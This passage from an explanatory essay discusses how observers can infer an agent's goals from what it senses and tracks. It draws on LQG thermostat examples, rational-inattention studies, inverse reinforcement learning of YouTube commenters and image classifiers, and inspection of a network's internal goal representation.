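In the LQG problem, Q and R specify the goal but affect the sensor only through Θ, so different goals can lead to the same sensor. For the thermostat, where A = B = 1, the equations simplify to Θ = Q, so the weight on effort, R, doesn't affect which thermometer is best. An owner with Q = 2 and R = 1 would choose the same thermometer as the relaxed owner, who has Q = 2 and R = 4. But that owner's thermostat would correct 73% of the estimated gap each period, while the relaxed owner's corrects 50%.

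A sensor can also leave out the only variable the agent cares about. Suppose hot water runs through pipes under two gardens, and the soil temperature follows the water temperature an hour later. One gardener wants to hold the water at a certain temperature, perhaps to protect the pipes, while the other cares only about the soil. They put the same weights on errors and effort. The second gardener's losses are the same as the first's but arrive an hour later, so both have the same K and Θ.

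Both gardeners' sensors measure only the water. By the time the soil reaches a given temperature, the second gardener can no longer do anything about it, so the soil has no weight in Θ. An observer who assumed that the gardener wants whatever the sensor measures would wrongly conclude that the second gardener cares about the water in the pipes rather than the soil.

Tracking therefore shows that a variable helps the agent choose actions, but not why. The variable may be an end in itself or a means to one. If the agent must choose from a fixed list of instruments, it may also read an instrument only as evidence about something else, as a sailor might watch for birds to find land.

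### Expensive information and old goals

The ratio of the errors reveals the ratio of the stakes only if information about both quantities costs the same. Suppose the grower pays λ₁ for each bit about temperature and λ₂ for each bit about humidity. From the earlier formula for priced information, the errors for quantities the grower tracks satisfy

D₂/D₁ = (λ₂/λ₁) × (w₁/w₂)

If an agent's error is 0.125 for temperature and 0.5 for humidity, temperature may matter four times as much to it, or the two may matter equally and information about humidity may take four times as much effort to get. From the errors, we can infer only the ratio of effort to stakes for each quantity.

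The same is true of choices. Whether the bus was fast on 50% or 40% of days, the traveller's odds of taking it were four times as high on fast days as on slow ones. According to Matějka and McKay's formula, this factor equals 2 to the power of the payoff difference divided by λ, so a fast bus is worth two bits more to the traveller than a slow one.

An observer can work this out without knowing how often the traveller expects the bus to be fast, because the expectations cancel out. But to convert the two bits into money, the observer must know the price the traveller pays per bit. If the observer knows the payoffs in money instead, the calculation gives that price.

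Kristensen and Zhu extend this approach to populations in which people differ in ways the analyst can't see. With enough variation in the observable features of people and options, the analyst can still recover how these features affect payoffs and the price of information, up to a choice of units. The analyst generally can't also recover people's prior beliefs without assuming these beliefs are close to the truth. The analyst also learns little about options that people never choose, just as the grower who ignored humidity revealed only a lower bound.

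What an agent tracks may also reflect a goal it no longer has. In the search experiments, people sometimes kept attending to a colour after it stopped being rewarded. The networks that Schaffner and colleagues retrained with a frozen encoder would mislead an observer in the same way, because their encoders still suited the old accuracy rule.

A trace can even match a goal the agent never had at any one time. If the grower who used one sensor for two crops spent three quarters of the year on the first, the errors would suggest that temperature matters about 1.9 times as much as humidity, a ratio that was true of neither crop.

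### What observers have recovered from behaviour

Economists recognized long ago that they can't separate what people notice from what they want by looking at choices alone. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) traces the point to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak, who called the two causes "perceptibility and desirability". Caplin argues that researchers need richer data, such as how often people choose each option in each state of the world. Psychologists have collected such data since the 1830s.

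Caplin and Dean show how to use such data, together with known payoffs, to put bounds on the cost of attention. In the ball experiment, people were 67% accurate when playing for 5 points and 75% accurate when playing for 95. Settling for 67% when playing for 95 points would have lost them 7.6 points on average, so the extra attention must have cost them no more than that. Reaching 75% when playing for 5 points would have gained them 0.4 points on average, and they chose not to, so the extra attention must have cost at least 0.4.

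The intermediate rewards narrow this wide range. If we make the same comparison for each step from 5 to 95 points and add up the results, the cost is between 2.7 and 5.2 points. In some cases, enough different rewards make the bounds very tight.

To find a goal, the observer has to treat the payoffs as unknown too. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a version for rationally inattentive agents. The observer sees the true state and the agent's action in several environments that differ only in their rewards, then searches computationally for rewards and attention costs that satisfy NIAS and NIAC, the conditions for using and choosing information optimally.

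The result is a set of possible goals that explain the data equally well. If the data come from only one environment, any cost of attention fits them. The conditions also hold trivially for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes and has no information costs, so Caplin and Dean require the agent to strictly prefer at least one of its choices to an alternative.

Some behaviour is impossible to explain even when the payoffs are unknown. One of Caplin and Dean's examples works like a choice between vending machines. Two machines are unmarked, one selling coffee and the other tea, and a third always sells coffee. When all three are available, a customer always finds out which unmarked machine has coffee and uses it. The customer could have had coffee from the third machine without finding out, so finding out must cost nothing. But when the third machine is removed, the same customer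 always uses the left-hand machine and sometimes gets tea. Whichever drink the customer prefers, no cost of attention can explain both habits.

In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) applied the method to about 140,000 YouTube videos. They treated each category's viewers as one agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day, and the action was the number of comments and the balance of likes and dislikes after two days. Ten of the 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed the test, and the inferred payoffs predicted behaviour with 83% accuracy. Only two categories fit the mutual-information cost.

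Hoiles and colleagues conclude that people prefer to comment on popular videos. But a video with more viewers has more people who might comment, so it could get more comments even if nobody cared about its popularity. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it treats all the viewers as one decision maker. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to show that the inferred payoffs are what people want.

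*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) analysed 200 neural networks with five standard designs. The networks sorted small images into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and their decisions comfortably passed the test for rational inattention. The payoffs and costs inferred from those decisions also predicted how accurate a network would be after training on noisier images, with an error of at most 5.9 percentage points for any class.

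Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also looked for the simplest payoffs that explained each group of networks. For one group, which used the VGG16 design, these payoffs made recognising trucks about 120 times as important as recognising ships. For another group with the same design but a different training schedule, ships were about 12 times as important as trucks. The schedules differed only in whether the size of the training steps halved every 20 or every 30 passes through the data, and the dataset contained equal numbers of trucks and ships. The schedule may have changed what the networks learned, or the reversal may come from picking one of many solutions that fit. Either way, these payoffs don't describe the goal the networks were trained on.

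*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* takes the opposite approach, assuming the observer knows the goal and must infer what a driver overlooks. In one test, 1,000 simulated drivers crossed a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver had a different tendency to notice or ignore each kind of object. From 125 drives per driver, the method recovered the tendencies for ice and cones well but did much worse for parked cars.

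Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive, but only 10 for hitting a cone. Planning a good route therefore made almost every driver attend to parked cars, whatever their usual tendency. The more a feature mattered to the goal, the less the drivers' behaviour revealed about their other reasons for noticing it.

The method also worked on realistic traffic. The researchers simulated 215 drivers in ten scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and recovered each driver's tendencies from 80 drives, or about 12 minutes of driving. But in both tests, they simulated the drivers with the same model they used to infer the tendencies. They have not yet tested the method on people or tried to infer goals and attention together.

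Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers see everything, so it can explain driving over ice only as random error or as something the driver finds rewarding. For a driver who tended to overlook ice, the best explanation it found predicted the wrong route. The predicted driver mostly avoided one of two icy patches that the real driver crossed about equally often, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. An observer who ignores the limits of attention can therefore mistake an oversight for a desire and predict behaviour badly.

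### Looking for a goal inside a network

A researcher who can inspect a network's internal state can measure which features of the world it distinguishes, and how precisely, without relying on the network's behaviour. If the network has limited capacity, these measurements give a list of the variables that matter for its choices, roughly in order of importance. They don't show which values of those variables the network is trying to bring about.

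Gaps in the list of what an agent tracks can be more informative than the entries. If a network's internal state contains no information about humidity, its actions can't depend on humidity. But the network could still have a goal that involves humidity, just as the second gardener cared about soil without measuring it. The researcher also has to be sure the information is absent, because a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

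The fact that a network tracks a feature is weaker evidence about its goal when the network has spare capacity or was trained to do more than earn reward. Pendharkar's networks kept information about the corner patch whenever they were trained to reconstruct the image, even if the patch had no effect on reward.

The list also depends on how the researcher describes the network's internal state. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents, and shows that many different world models can produce exactly the same relationship between an agent's actions and what it observes. Some of the most compact models are harder to interpret because they use quasi-probabilities, which work like probabilities but can be negative. If a trained network used such a model, its internal variables might not correspond to anything people have a name for.

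To find out which outcomes a network pursues, a researcher needs its goal representation, the part that specifies those outcomes. In a thermostat, this includes the setpoint, which the controller subtracts from the filter's estimate. A goal trace is an effect of the goal on the sensing stage, so changing the trace doesn't change the goal.

Suppose someone secretly replaces the fussy owner's thermometer with the relaxed owner's. The variance of the estimation error rises from 0.33 to 1, and the average loss from temperature and effort rises from 15 to 21 per period. The temperature varies more, but its average is still the fussy owner's setpoint. If someone instead raises the setpoint by 5 degrees, the room settles 5 degrees higher, and the controller holds it there as steadily as before.

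Removing a variable from a network's internal state should have a similar effect to replacing the thermometer. A grower who could no longer sense humidity would act as if it were normal and grow the same crop less well. If the grower could buy another sensor, the original stakes would still make humidity worth measuring. A network that continued to train on the same reward might relearn what the researcher had removed.

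Changing the content of an estimate is different from changing its precision. If someone adds 5 degrees to every estimate that reaches the control rule, the thermostat will hold the room 5 degrees cooler, as if they had lowered the setpoint by 5. But this works only as long as the estimates are wrong, and an agent with another way to check the temperature could discover the error and correct it.

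The same kind of intervention can help to find the setpoint. A researcher could feed the control rule a range of temperature estimates and see at which one it switches from heating to cooling. How strongly the thermostat responds on either side would reveal K, and for this thermostat

Q/R = K² / (1 − K)

If the researcher also knows the agent's penalty per bit of information, they can work out Θ, which here equals Q, from the thermometer's precision. The sensor and the control rule together then determine the whole goal: the setpoint, the weight on temperature and the weight on effort. In a network, the researcher could use the list of tracked variables to choose which estimates to vary in this way. But a network may have many goals, and the value at which its behaviour switches may depend on which one it is pursuing at the time.
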